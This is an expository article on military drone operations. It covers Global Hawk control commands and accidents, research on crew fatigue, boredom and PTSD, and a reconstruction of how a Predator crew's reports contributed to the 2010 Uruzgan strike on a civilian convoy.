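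Even in override, the pilot has limited control over the aircraft. It will climb or descend at no more than 1,600 feet a minute, and the pilot can slow it to no more than 10 knots below the planned speed. Each of the six commands pauses the route, adjusts it, or moves the aircraft to another part of the plan, but none rewrites the route.

Planners can check the ground beneath a stored route in advance, but they cannot check every direct path a pilot might later command. Suppose the route bends around a 9,000-foot mountain while the aircraft is climbing through 7,000 feet. If the pilot sends a go-to command for a waypoint beyond the bend, the aircraft flies straight toward the waypoint and into the mountain. Molinari warns that this command does not guarantee clearance from terrain until the aircraft has passed the chosen waypoint. The same warning covers the suspend command, which starts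 an oval from the aircraft's current position, and the land command, which can send the aircraft straight to the start of the approach. Molinari does not give this warning for the return-to-base command, presumably because planners have already checked that route. No terrain reaches 50,000 feet, so the danger is confined to the climb and the descent.

If the pilot sends the land command after the aircraft has passed the start of the approach, the command also switches off the automatic go-around, in which the software abandons a poor approach and the aircraft climbs away. The aircraft is then committed to landing.

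The pilot has no command for getting the aircraft out of a steep roll or dive. The designers expected the software to keep it out of such positions. If it ended up in one, Molinari's only advice was either to wait and see whether it recovered or to end the flight.

### A lost link, minute by minute

A Global Hawk once lost its link while spiralling down to land at Beale Air Force Base in California. It kept descending for 30 seconds, a delay that planners had set beforehand, then began to climb and sent an alert to air traffic control. The link soon came back and the aircraft resumed its approach, according to the trade magazine Flight International. Northrop suspected that a dead zone directly above the ground station had interrupted the link.

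A longer break tests more of the plan. *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) describes an aircraft with orders to hold for three hours and fuel for only two. Cantwell, a brigadier general, commanded NATO's Global Hawk force in Sicily at the time. The hypothetical flight below uses that three-hour hold and the 30-second delay from Beale. The holding area is ten minutes away, and the base is an hour beyond it.

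| Time | What the aircraft does | What someone must have decided already |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Loses the link and carries on with its last command | How long to wait before treating the break as real |
| 12:00:30 | Alerts air traffic control and turns towards the holding area | Where to hold and at what height, away from storms, borders and missiles |
| 12:10 | Starts flying ovals | How long to hold |
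| 15:10 | Leaves for the base | A route home that clears the ground |
| 16:10 | Lands by itself | Which runway to use, what to do after a bad approach, and where to taxi |

The whole sequence takes four hours and ten minutes. If the aircraft has six hours of fuel at noon, it lands with plenty to spare. If the crew has stayed longer than planned over an earlier target and only two hours and ten minutes of fuel remain at noon, the engine stops at 14:10 with an hour of holding still to go, because the plan has no instruction to leave early. If the pilot had shortened the hold before the link failed, to 30 minutes, the aircraft would have reached the base with half an hour of fuel left.

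Planners make most of these choices before take-off, and the pilot revises them in flight. The best choice also depends on who else is nearby. NASA (2009) set different rules for Ikhana, its research version of the Predator B. After losing its link, Ikhana would keep its altitude and follow its filed route for 15 minutes, broadcasting the standard code for a radio failure, then turn back along the same route. Air traffic controllers like this because they already know the route. But a Global Hawk flying at 350 knots would cover almost 90 nautical miles in that time, which could take it over a border.

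### From the F-16 to point-and-click flying

Cantwell started out flying the F-16, a small and very agile fighter, and moved to the RQ-4D Phoenix, NATO's version of the Global Hawk. Some things became easier, because the Phoenix holds its speed, turns, climbs and descends with almost no help. It also lands itself, which Cantwell considers ideal in a strong crosswind or poor visibility.

Flying near a border was harder in the RQ-4D than in the F-16 because the RQ-4D needs much more room to turn. In the F-16, Cantwell's last resort was a 90-degree turn at four to five times the force of gravity. The RQ-4D banks at less than 20 degrees. The radius of a level turn is the speed squared, divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. At 350 knots and a 20-degree bank, the radius is about nine kilometres. An F-16 making Cantwell's turn at the same speed would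 have a radius of 700 to 850 metres.

A broken link adds to the distance. The RQ-4D has several backup links, but switching between them takes time, and the aircraft meanwhile keeps following the pilot's last command. If it were heading straight for a border and began to turn after 30 seconds, it would fly more than five kilometres before the turn and another nine during it. Cantwell's solution is to switch off the backup links. The aircraft then either receives commands at once over the main link or starts its lost-link plan, which near a border means an immediate turn away. This sacrifices some reliability so that the pilot knows what the aircraft will do.

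Cantwell also describes when the pilot has to override the software. During a landing, the aircraft goes around automatically if it detects a doubtful navigation reading, a poor approach angle or uneven fuel. This is sensible in most weather, but in icing it could send the aircraft back up to circle in the ice, so the pilot turns the automatic go-around off. The pilot can still command one by hand if the landing looks unsafe.

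The aircraft cannot account for borders, enemy missiles, its fuel state or the gradual failure of its systems on its own, so it relies on the pilot to do so. Engineers could automate more of this work, but Cantwell says each new sensor or connection costs millions of dollars to build and certify as safe to fly, and that keeping a person in the loop is often cheaper. That is a fair argument about budgets, but the pilot can help only while the link works, so this approach helps least in the situations that worry Cantwell most.

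### Accidents from the plan and the software

On 6 December 1999 a Global Hawk returned early to Edwards with a temperature problem in its electronics bay. It landed normally and stopped. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the commanded speed was 155 knots, about 180 miles an hour, and puts the damage at $5.3 million.

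The planning software set that taxi speed automatically, according to Williams (2006) in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in height by more than a set amount, the software set the speed between them to 155 knots, the aircraft's descent speed. Its developers had not expected two points on the ground to differ by that much. The aircraft was also using a backup landing plan because Edwards was busy, and nobody had checked the plan's taxi instructions. The crew did not know about the speed until the aircraft was moving.

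Nine months earlier, in March 1999, a stray radio command had destroyed another Global Hawk, worth $45 million. Staff at a test range in Nevada were trying out a transmitter that orders an aircraft to end its flight. The Global Hawk was over a different range but flying high enough to receive the signal, and it crashed. Flight International reports that the rules required staff to coordinate radio frequencies only within a single range. Those rules suited aircraft that flew lower.

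The crash of 21 June 2017 happened much faster. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* covers a flight from Edwards to Beale by an aircraft with four navigation units, each of which independently measured the aircraft's position and the angle of its wings and nose. The pilot had switched two of them off after take-off, as the standard procedure required. At 13:09:30 one of the other two began to indicate falsely that the left wing was dropping. Three seconds later the software rolled the aircraft to the right to compensate. Within another three seconds the aircraft was almost upside down, with its engine at full throttle and its nose falling. It broke up about 34 seconds after the first false reading, at a loss of $79 million.

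Each correction would have been reasonable if the reading had been true. The software should have detected the faulty unit but did not, and tests never explained why the unit had failed. According to Air Force Times' *faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive break apart* (2018), if the crew had left all four units on, one of the two they switched off would have remained in control and kept supplying accurate data. The investigators found no human factors behind the crash. Unlike a pilot on board, the pilots on the ground could not look at the horizon. They had followed the procedure, but they lost the link during the dive and had no command for recovering from it.

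In June 2018, a cracked pipe began to leak oil on a Global Hawk almost 12 hours into a flight from North Dakota to the Middle East. The engine stopped 26 minutes after the first warnings. The pilot glided towards a naval base at Rota in Spain for nearly an hour, realised the aircraft would not reach it, and ditched in the sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three airfields in Portugal were closer, but because of administrative problems no one had added them to the list of available airfields, so the flight plan had no waypoints for them. Without waypoints, the pilot would have had to land the aircraft manually, which Global Hawk pilots do not learn to do. The crash cost $98.83 million.

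The investigators also blamed overconfidence. They thought the Global Hawk's "near flawless performance" over 295,000 flight hours, along with the pressure to fly, had led the unit to overlook the risks of repeated long flights. Missing emergency airfields can go unnoticed for years when an aircraft almost never needs them.

The crash at Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021 came closest to ordinary pilot error, although nobody was flying by hand. The aircraft had been flying for nearly 14 hours when the mission pilot's workstation froze at about 6:16 a.m. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that the pilot had requested several detailed status reports within a minute, at about the time the workstation froze. Investigators did not establish that the requests caused the freeze.

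The aircraft started home on a stored route. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) explains that the pilot should have cut the control link before the aircraft reached the start of the approach, so that it could descend and land by itself. The pilot cut the link too late, and the aircraft was still too high when it neared the runway. Its software therefore began a missed approach, a stored loop that leads to another landing attempt.

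A second pilot, with an instructor alongside, then took control from the launch and recovery station. They needed to command a new flight route, but the pilot sent an altitude override, which changed the aircraft's height and left it on the missed-approach loop. Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed that the aircraft was about 4,000 feet too high at the point where the final descent begins. Descending 4,000 feet takes two and a half minutes even at 1,600 feet a minute, the fastest rate in Molinari's list. The aircraft passed over the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles beyond the runway, 71 minutes after the workstation froze.

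Air Combat Command, which ran the investigation, attributed the accident to the pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct it. *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, by the British aviation safety charity CHIRP, puts more weight on the pilots' understanding. It argues that they did not know the control logic well enough and became less and less able to keep up with what the aircraft was doing. It adds that a pilot on board would have been less likely to stay 4,000 feet too high. Both explanations fit the facts, but when a pilot and an instructor share the same misunderstanding, their training or their displays probably contributed to it.

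### From autonomous aircraft to remotely piloted aircraft

The Global Hawk's designers imagined a fully autonomous aircraft. A crew would load a plan, launch the aircraft and collect the pictures. This concept began to change during the first test flights. Planning was slow, and commanders kept wanting pictures of places that were not in the plan. Operators in an Air Force test squadron found workarounds to make the aircraft photograph them.

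In war, a truck that an analyst notices may be gone long before anyone can prepare a new plan. According to Aviation Week's *USAF no longer viewing Global Hawk as an autonomous system, official says*, combat experience led the Air Force to drop the autonomous concept and operate the Global Hawk as a remotely piloted aircraft that could respond quickly to changes on the battlefield.

The new label matched the Air Force's intended use of the aircraft more closely than it matched the controls. In 2018 the pilot gliding towards Spain still could not land at an airfield missing from the plan. Northrop later worked on DYNAMO, a software update that allows crews to reroute the aircraft in flight, according to Joint Forces News' *Northrop Grumman Global Hawk DYNAMO Contract*. If it works as the company promises, it removes one of the main limits on the pilot, though someone will still have to check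 quickly that each new route clears the ground.

### Who needs to be a pilot?

If software does the flying, the person directing the aircraft with a mouse may not need traditional pilot training. The Air Force first used rated officers, who had qualified on crewed aircraft. It later created a separate course for officers who would fly only drones. In December 2015 it announced that enlisted airmen would also fly the Global Hawk, and the first of them finished their drone-pilot training in 2017. Starting with an unarmed aircraft avoided the question of whether enlisted pilots should fire weapons.

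The case for rated officers is that the hardest decisions still call for a pilot's judgement. Cantwell's decision to switch off the automatic go-around in icing, for example, required knowing what ice does to a wing as well as which box to click. Drone pilots also share the sky with crewed aircraft and have to talk to the same controllers.

Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, argues for specialist drone pilots in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018), a workshop record on drones in civil airspace. His training unit spent much more time on the aircraft's logic than on landings, because the aircraft lands itself. A pilot who does not know how the software will react to a fault cannot anticipate what the aircraft will do next. Carraway thought the Air Force had "turned a corner" when it began training drone pilots without sending them to pilot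 school. The Grand Forks crash supports the emphasis on logic, since the crew had trouble with the missed-approach software rather than with handling the aircraft.

Carraway's argument applies to enlisted airmen as much as to officers. If the essential skill is understanding the software, becoming an officer does not teach it. The best objection is about authority, because the pilot may have to refuse a request to fly closer to a border or tell a senior officer that the aircraft must come home. But the Air Force can give enlisted pilots that authority by regulation, as it already does for officers who do the same job.

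There is little evidence on performance. The crews' flying hours in the 2017 accident report do show that total hours can be a poor measure of experience on this aircraft. The mission commander, who worked for Northrop, had more than 7,400 hours as a pilot but only 83 on the Global Hawk. One of the Air Force pilots monitoring the flight had about 1,200 hours, including 351 on the Global Hawk. That pilot had also flown it for 65 hours in the previous 90 days, compared with 20.5 for the mission commander. These differences did not affect the crash, so it doesn't show who was the better operator. Global Hawk crashes are also too rare to compare rated officers, specialists and enlisted pilots by accident rate. Simulator tests that gave all of them the same faults, such as a frozen workstation during an approach, would be much more informative.

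### The fleet in 2026

The fleet is now small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Global Hawk Drone Crashes in North Dakota* reported ten Block 40s in August 2021, including one that had just crashed. In May 2026 the Air Force moved three Block 40s permanently from Guam to Yokota Air Base in Japan. Satam (2026), in *Guam’s RQ-4B Global Hawks Permanently Relocate to Yokota Air Base*, reports that they had already been going there every summer to avoid typhoons, and that the Air Force wanted constant surveillance in the region. NASA has increased its funding to Northrop to keep older RQ-4As flying for SkyRange, a programme that supports flight tests, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Extends Global Hawk Use To Support Strong SkyRange Demand*.

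## Studies of drone crews: fatigue, boredom and psychological injury

Drone crews work in shifts around the clock and spend most of each shift watching a screen on which little happens. Air Force researchers have studied the effects since at least 2005. They have found widespread tiredness and boredom, but less post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a terrible experience keeps returning in memories or dreams and leaves a person tense and withdrawn.

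### Tired crews

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) reports tests of 28 Predator crew members in Nevada in the spring of 2005, before and after shifts supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In one test, each person pressed a button whenever a number lit up on a small device. Average reaction time rose by 10.9% over a shift, and the slowest tenth of responses became 17.8% slower. Reactions slowed most on the night shift.

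If a normal reaction takes a quarter of a second, the average rise adds less than three hundredths of a second, which hardly matters beside the satellite delay. The results from a flight simulator are more worrying. Twelve pilots had to change height, heading and speed at steady rates. After a shift, their speed errors were nearly three times as large on average, while their height and heading errors did not grow. The display showed how fast height and heading were changing, but the pilots had to work out in their heads how fast speed was changing. Tiredness therefore seems to have affected the part of the task that needed the most thought, and speed is critical in a landing.

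Thompson and colleagues also compared the crews with 44 people who flew on AWACS, a crewed radar aircraft with long missions and frequent deployments. Fifteen of the 28 Predator crew members (53.6%) had symptoms consistent with shift work sleep disorder, meaning insomnia or sleepiness caused by working hours, compared with 6.8% of the AWACS group. The groups were small and the researchers used a questionnaire, not a medical examination, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. All the Predator pilots and sensor operators were within Air Force limits on flying hours, and those who had flown more were not more tired. Limits written for aircrew who fly and then rest seem to do little to protect crews on rotating shifts.

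The squadron's pilots changed shifts every one or two weeks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*, researchers surveyed Predator crews again in December 2006, after some schedule changes, and found the results "essentially unchanged".

Ten years later, a special operations Reaper squadron was so short of people that it moved from 8-hour shifts to 12-hour shifts worked five days in a row. In *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018) studied 72 of its 145 pilots and sensor operators. Among the pilots, 30% described themselves as sleepy before a mission and 48% did afterwards. Some crew members worried about falling asleep on the drive home. Participants also rated their own performance through the shift from −3 to 3, where 0 was their normal level.

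| Hours into shift | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 12 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

Crews on both shifts thought they did their worst work in the last hours. An 8-hour shift would remove those hours, and Scheiman and colleagues recommended going back to it. The crews were judging their own work, and they knew that their leaders were asking about the longer shifts, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. However, the decline they reported is consistent with the slower reactions that Thompson and colleagues measured directly.

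### Why attention falls when little happens

About 92% of pilots and 62% of sensor operators in the 2005 squadron also called their work at least moderately boring. Those who were more bored reacted more slowly, but they were already slower at the start of a shift, so boredom may not have been the cause.

Psychologists have known for decades that people are poor at watching for rare events. Thompson and colleagues cite experiments in which performance began to fall after 20 to 35 minutes. With nothing to respond to, the body becomes less alert, and after each uneventful look at the screen, a person has less reason to expect anything from the next. Trying to stay alert is stressful, and the stress adds to the fatigue. Short turns at the screen help, but each change of operator adds a risk. In air traffic control, errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over.

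In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hart (2010) tested what people do during a long, quiet mission. Thirty volunteers, with an average age of 23, each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. Software planned the routes, and the volunteer approved plans, identified targets and authorised attacks. Only one target appeared each hour. The volunteers sat three to a room with snacks, phones and internet access while a camera recorded where they looked.

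The required tasks took less than 2% of the session, about four and a half minutes. The volunteers spent 11% of the session, about 27 minutes, working with the software, mostly on tasks they had set themselves. They paid full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22% and ignored the simulation for 44%. They paid full attention less as the hours passed.

Volunteers who did extra work found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well because each intervention interrupted the software's plan. Regular video game players were slower to destroy targets, and Hart suspected this was because they were used to more stimulation.

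Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) published the experiment in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, with a closer look at the best performers. The top scorer concentrated for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he kept switching back to the screen at the right moments. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

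The simulation prompted users when they had to make a decision, so they could look away and still respond. A sensor operator watching a courtyard gets no prompt when a child walks into it, so the result doesn't mean that Reaper crews should read magazines on duty. It applies better to supervising an automated flight, where an alarm can call the pilot back, than to watching people.

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013) describes a later experiment with the same kind of simulation. It found that periodic alerts could help people who were often distracted but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. Militaries could also choose crews by personality, since the best performers tended to be conscientious, but Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might also hesitate to fire a weapon (*Driving drones can be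 a drag*).

### How common is post-traumatic stress?

The largest of these studies, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 1,084 Predator and Reaper crew members online. Each person rated 17 symptoms over the past month, such as disturbing memories, avoiding reminders and trouble sleeping. Forty-seven people (4.3%) reported the combination of symptoms that psychiatrists then required for a diagnosis of PTSD. Only 17 people (1.6%) also reached the higher score that researchers recommend for estimating how common PTSD is in a military population.

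Most of the newer evidence is second-hand. A recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact on post-traumatic stress disorder in military personnel*, concludes that PTSD rates among drone operators are comparable to those of some combat troops, and sometimes higher. It cites a study that found a rate of 8.2% among US Army operators. The figures below measure different things, so only large differences between them are informative. All but the Army figure come from Chappelle and colleagues.

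| Group | Rate of PTSD | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone crews, survey | 4.3% | Symptoms in the past month |
| Air Force drone crews, medical records | Under 1% | Diagnosed and treated cases |
| US Army drone operators | 8.2% | New cases within 24 months |
| Troops returning from deployment | 10–18% | Varies; other estimates start at 4% |
| US adults | 3.5% | Cases in any 12 months |

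Air Force drone crews probably have less PTSD than troops who fought on the ground. Their rate is not clearly lower than the general public's, even though the Air Force screens their health before they start. The Army figure covers two years, and Army operators often deploy with the units they support and face some danger, so it does not contradict the Air Force figure. Chappelle and colleagues cite a study of medical records that found similar rates of mental health problems in drone operators and in pilots who had deployed in crewed aircraft.

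Screeners see much of the same video as the crews. Tennies (2019), writing in an Air Force journal, reports that studies from 2009 to 2015 found many cases of burnout, distress and PTSD among both crews and the intelligence analysts who support drone missions.

### What an anonymous survey misses

The gap between 4.3% in the survey and under 1% in the medical records suggests that many people with symptoms do not see a doctor. A diagnosis can stop someone from flying. Anonymity reduces the fear of losing flight status, but commanders emailed the survey to crews, who could fill it in at their workstations, so some may still have understated their symptoms.

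About half of those invited to take the survey did not reply. For the true PTSD rate to reach 10%, the bottom of the range for returning troops, about 15% of those who didn't reply would need to have had PTSD, more than three times the rate among those who did. That is possible, but only if people with PTSD were much less likely to reply. About 57% of crews in Air Combat Command replied, but only 27% of those in special operations, the command whose overworked squadron Scheiman and colleagues later studied. The survey also left out anyone who had already quit because of the job.

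More fundamentally, the checklist did not cover moral injury, the lasting distress people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. None of its 17 items mentions guilt or shame. A sensor operator who believes a strike killed the wrong family could get a low score if they sleep well and have no flashbacks. The recent review describes moral injury as a significant burden for operators, but PTSD rates don't measure how many have it.

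### Watching one person, then going home

A jet crew usually leaves soon after dropping its bombs, but a Reaper crew may watch a house for weeks and see the same man leave for work, meet friends and play with his children. If the crew is ordered to strike, it sees the missile hit him. The aircraft often stays afterward so the crew can inspect the damage and report who is dead. The crew is in no danger, but it sees the death more closely and for longer than most pilots do.

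Drone crews fight from their home base and may do so for years, so they don't have the single return after months away when military doctors usually check soldiers for PTSD. A sensor operator can watch a man die in the afternoon and be at a child's football practice that evening, unable to talk about the secret mission. PBS reports that researchers found this daily switch to be a particular psychological challenge of the work. The Air Force has since placed psychologists with security clearances in drone units so that crews can talk about classified missions.

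But home life can be stressful for more ordinary reasons. In the special operations squadron, 13 to 15% of crew members reported high stress before a mission and only 8 to 10% afterwards. If missions were the main source of stress, the rate should have been higher afterwards. Interviews pointed to workloads and family duties that people could not fit around their shifts. Earlier surveys had similar results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots surveyed between 2009 and 2011 reported high stress, which researchers linked more to long, erratic schedules than to combat. The rate for sensor operators on the unarmed Global Hawk was 48%, so firing weapons cannot be the whole explanation.

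### Does distance make killing easier?

Critics of drones argue that distance makes killing easier because the crew risks nothing, hears nothing and sees the target as a small figure on a screen, much as in a video game. Many who have worked with crews reply that high-resolution video makes killing more intimate for them than for a bomber pilot, and that they suffer as a result.

The low rate of PTSD is poor evidence for the critics' claim. People may cope well because they believe in the mission, and the crews in the study that PBS describes were proud of protecting troops on the ground. None of these researchers measured how readily crews fired, or how often they refused or asked for more time. A crew's conversation before a strike, such as the one in the 2010 Uruzgan transcript, is more relevant than how its members feel months later.

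If the video causes the harm, people who have watched more strikes should have more symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues found that crew members with more than two years in their post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely. Exhaustion could explain these results as well as the argument about intimacy does, because the researchers did not record how many strikes each person had seen. Time in post and working hours together explained only about 3% of the variation.

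Other findings suggest that most people can watch such scenes without becoming ill. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) covers 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had seen battlefield scenes on screen. Their average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis, although an average can hide a few severe cases. The American researchers cited by PBS also found only limited stress from watching people die on video.

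The two sides are partly answering different questions, since distance could make it easier to fire while the video could still make the strike harder to live with afterwards, at least for some crew members. We would learn much more from a study that matched each person's symptoms to the strikes they took part in, and included jet crews for comparison, than from another general survey.

### Too few crews, and the status of the job

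Long shifts are partly a staffing problem. A 2019 audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), quoted by UAS Vision, found that the Air Force's need for drone pilots grew by 76% in the years after fiscal 2013, while its need for fighter pilots stayed about the same. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) had found that the Air Force was moving some of the work to the Air National Guard but had not fully followed four of five basic principles of workforce planning.

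The Air Force aimed to have enough people by 2024 to give drone units regular breaks from combat, as other units have between deployments. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the service was missing its staffing targets and not tracking its overall progress. The Washington Times (2020) reported that crews had been below their authorised numbers since at least 2016.

Promotion has improved more clearly. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that drone pilots had generally been promoted at rates similar to other pilots' since 2013. Officials credited the creation of a separate career field with producing stronger candidates. A gap remained in promotions to colonel, which only 20% of eligible drone pilots received in 2016, compared with 63% of fighter pilots. Stars and Stripes notes GAO's warning that so few drone pilots were eligible that one or two promotions could change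 the rate a great deal. Drone pilots also had fewer of the staff jobs that officers need to advance.

By 2026 the Air Force had enlisted airmen flying Global Hawks and could land drones by satellite link, but neither change shortens a Reaper mission crew's night shift. A 27-hour flight needs at least four crews on eight-hour shifts or three on twelve-hour shifts, so a short-staffed squadron still has a strong reason to choose the longer shift.

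## Uruzgan, 2010: how a drone crew's reports turned a civilian convoy into a target

The fullest public record of what a drone crew says before a strike comes from the morning of 21 February 2010, when two US Army helicopters attacked a pickup and two SUVs on a mountain road in Afghanistan and killed at least 15 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. The drone did not fire, but its crew's reports helped persuade an Army captain that the passengers were Taliban fighters coming to surround the captain's soldiers.

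*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), published by the Los Angeles Times, contains the crew's intercom and radio conversations. After a court challenge, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the Army's inquiry file, which is more than 2,000 pages long, and published it as *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory used both records to reconstruct the morning's events in a series of blog essays, including *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and its sequel, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations.

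### Who was watching, and from where

Around 3 a.m., helicopters landed a team of twelve American special forces soldiers, an air controller and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. They had come to find a workshop that made roadside bombs, but had to wait in the dark until 6:15 a.m. to start searching. An ambush on an earlier mission had wounded five of the captain's soldiers. Now the team's radios were picking up Taliban messages calling fighters together for an attack. The threat was probably real, but it did not come from the vehicles.

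The vehicles carried more than 30 people from villages in the next province, among them shopkeepers, students, patients on their way to a doctor and families visiting relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they had set out together before dawn for safety.

| Who | Where | What they could see and hear |
|---|---|---|
| The captain (ground force commander) and the air controller | Khod | Intercepted Taliban messages and the aircraft radio; no video, no chat room |
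| Predator crew: pilot, sensor operator, mission intelligence coordinator | Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | The best video; radio to the air controller; text chat with the screeners |
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Poorer video; text chat with the crew; not the crew's radio |
| Special forces command post | Kandahar, southern Afghanistan | Video, maps, text chat and the captain's reports |
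| The command post above it | Bagram, north of Kabul | Video; telephone to Kandahar |
| Crews of two Kiowa helicopters | Tarin Kowt, then a base near Khod | Radio; no Predator video |

The Predator's camera had a narrow view, and the sensor operator kept it on the pickup in front, so the screeners usually saw only that vehicle and part of the second. The people in the open back of the pickup were all male. The women and children were inside the SUVs, out of sight unless they got out, and for much of the night the infrared camera showed everyone only as pale or dark shapes. The crew debated at length whether one SUV was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. Gregory suggests this was because they found cars easier to recognise than Afghans.

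The captain could not see the Predator's video because the team had left its video receiver behind as impractical on a mission with small all-terrain vehicles. The captain therefore depended on the pilot's reports, which the air controller relayed. The Predator crew did not know that the team had no receiver.

### From headlights to a "convoy"

Suspicion of the vehicles began before the Predator crew joined. At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft circling above Khod, spotted vehicles with their headlights on about five kilometres away. The air controller immediately called them "bad" and spoke of "trying to get enough to engage". At 05:12, before anyone had identified a weapon, the controller radioed that the team needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone associated with them.

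Under the rules of engagement, a strike required positive identification and a sign that the people in the vehicles intended an imminent attack. The captain held back because he or she thought the vehicles were too far away and the evidence of weapons was too thin. The crew in Nevada therefore spent the next hours looking for more evidence. The main exchanges, in Afghan time, were as follows.

| Time | What the watchers saw or wrote | What the pilot told the air controller |
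|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | Screeners report a possible weapon on a man in the pickup | "Possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners report one child, then two | "Two possible children" |
| 05:41 | Crew sees what looks like a scuffle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| About 06:15 | Passengers get out and pray | 18 people out of the vehicles and spreading out |
| 07:10 | Screeners write that the vehicles seem to be leaving the area | Position and direction, without the screeners' opinion |
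| About 07:35 | Screeners count 21 men, no women and two possible children | The same count, then the crew's own guess of "early teens" |
| About 08:46 | Helicopters attack | |

The crew resisted reports of children more than reports of rifles. When the coordinator read out the first report of a child, the sensor operator swore and said, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles, and asked why they had not written "possible". A minute later the pilot added the word. Gregory notes that the screeners' messages had no such qualification when an intelligence sergeant read them out to investigators, although the sergeant later maintained that every sighting before the strike had been only "possible".

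In the pilot's defence, when the crew could not confirm something the screeners had reported, the pilot usually passed it on as a possibility. This is reasonable for a single sighting, but it causes trouble when a crew finds it much easier to confirm what it expects, because the reports that reach the ground are then biased towards those expectations. For example, the crew reported human shields without first consulting the screeners, who had written at about the same moment that a man was helping a child into an SUV. It is impossible to tell whether both groups were describing the same event.

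Soon after six the vehicles stopped and the passengers knelt for the dawn prayer, as devout Muslims do everywhere. "They're praying," said the sensor operator, adding that this was what the Taliban did. The coordinator predicted "something nefarious". The lead screener, who later doubted that the vehicles were hostile, also found the prayer suspicious, because instructors had taught the screeners that fighters pray before an attack.

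Shortly before seven, two F-15E jets flew overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The air controller wondered whether the drivers were avoiding a fight or trying to flank the soldiers by coming round to attack from the side. In Florida, the lead screener and a colleague tracked the route on a digital map and saw that the drivers had passed every road back towards the village. The lead screener typed that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", blue forces being the Americans and their allies. The coordinator replied that the jets had spooked the drivers.

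The pilot never passed that message on. When investigators later asked why, the pilot said that treating the vehicles as a flanking force was the conservative choice because it kept the soldiers safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had always understood "conservative" to mean holding fire.

At 07:40 the air controller announced that the captain had positive identification, based on the weapons, the make-up of the group and the intercepted messages (*Anatomy of a tragic error*, The Week's reprint of David Cloud's 2011 reconstruction for the Los Angeles Times). The evidence on weapons was slight. The Army inquiry found that in more than three and a half hours the watchers had positively identified only three weapons, possibly the same one three times. Many Afghans own rifles, so three weapons among some 20 men suggested, if anything, that the group was not an attack force.

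### The last half hour

The officers in Kandahar became less certain as the captain grew more so. The day-shift captain in Kandahar had taken over at 07:35 and sent for a military lawyer, Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after eight. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike, because the vehicles were moving away, the screeners had reported children, and a few rifles did not show hostile intent. In a later interview, however, he said that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat all along.

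At 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the post at Bagram, telephoned Kandahar and pressed for a strike. Benton had been watching the same video and believed the vehicles were still heading for Khod, although a symbol in the corner of the picture showed they were not. The commander at Kandahar instead accepted another unit's offer to send Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, if possible without firing.

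Nobody told this to the captain at Khod, whom new intercepts had convinced that a second Taliban group was coming from the south and that the vehicles would complete the encirclement. The captain testified to warning Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that the strike was coming. Investigators could not check this because Kandahar's surviving records of the captain's reports stop before 07:00. Gregory adds in *Angry Eyes (2)* that the officers at Kandahar thought the Kiowas were away refuelling, when they were waiting at a nearby base.

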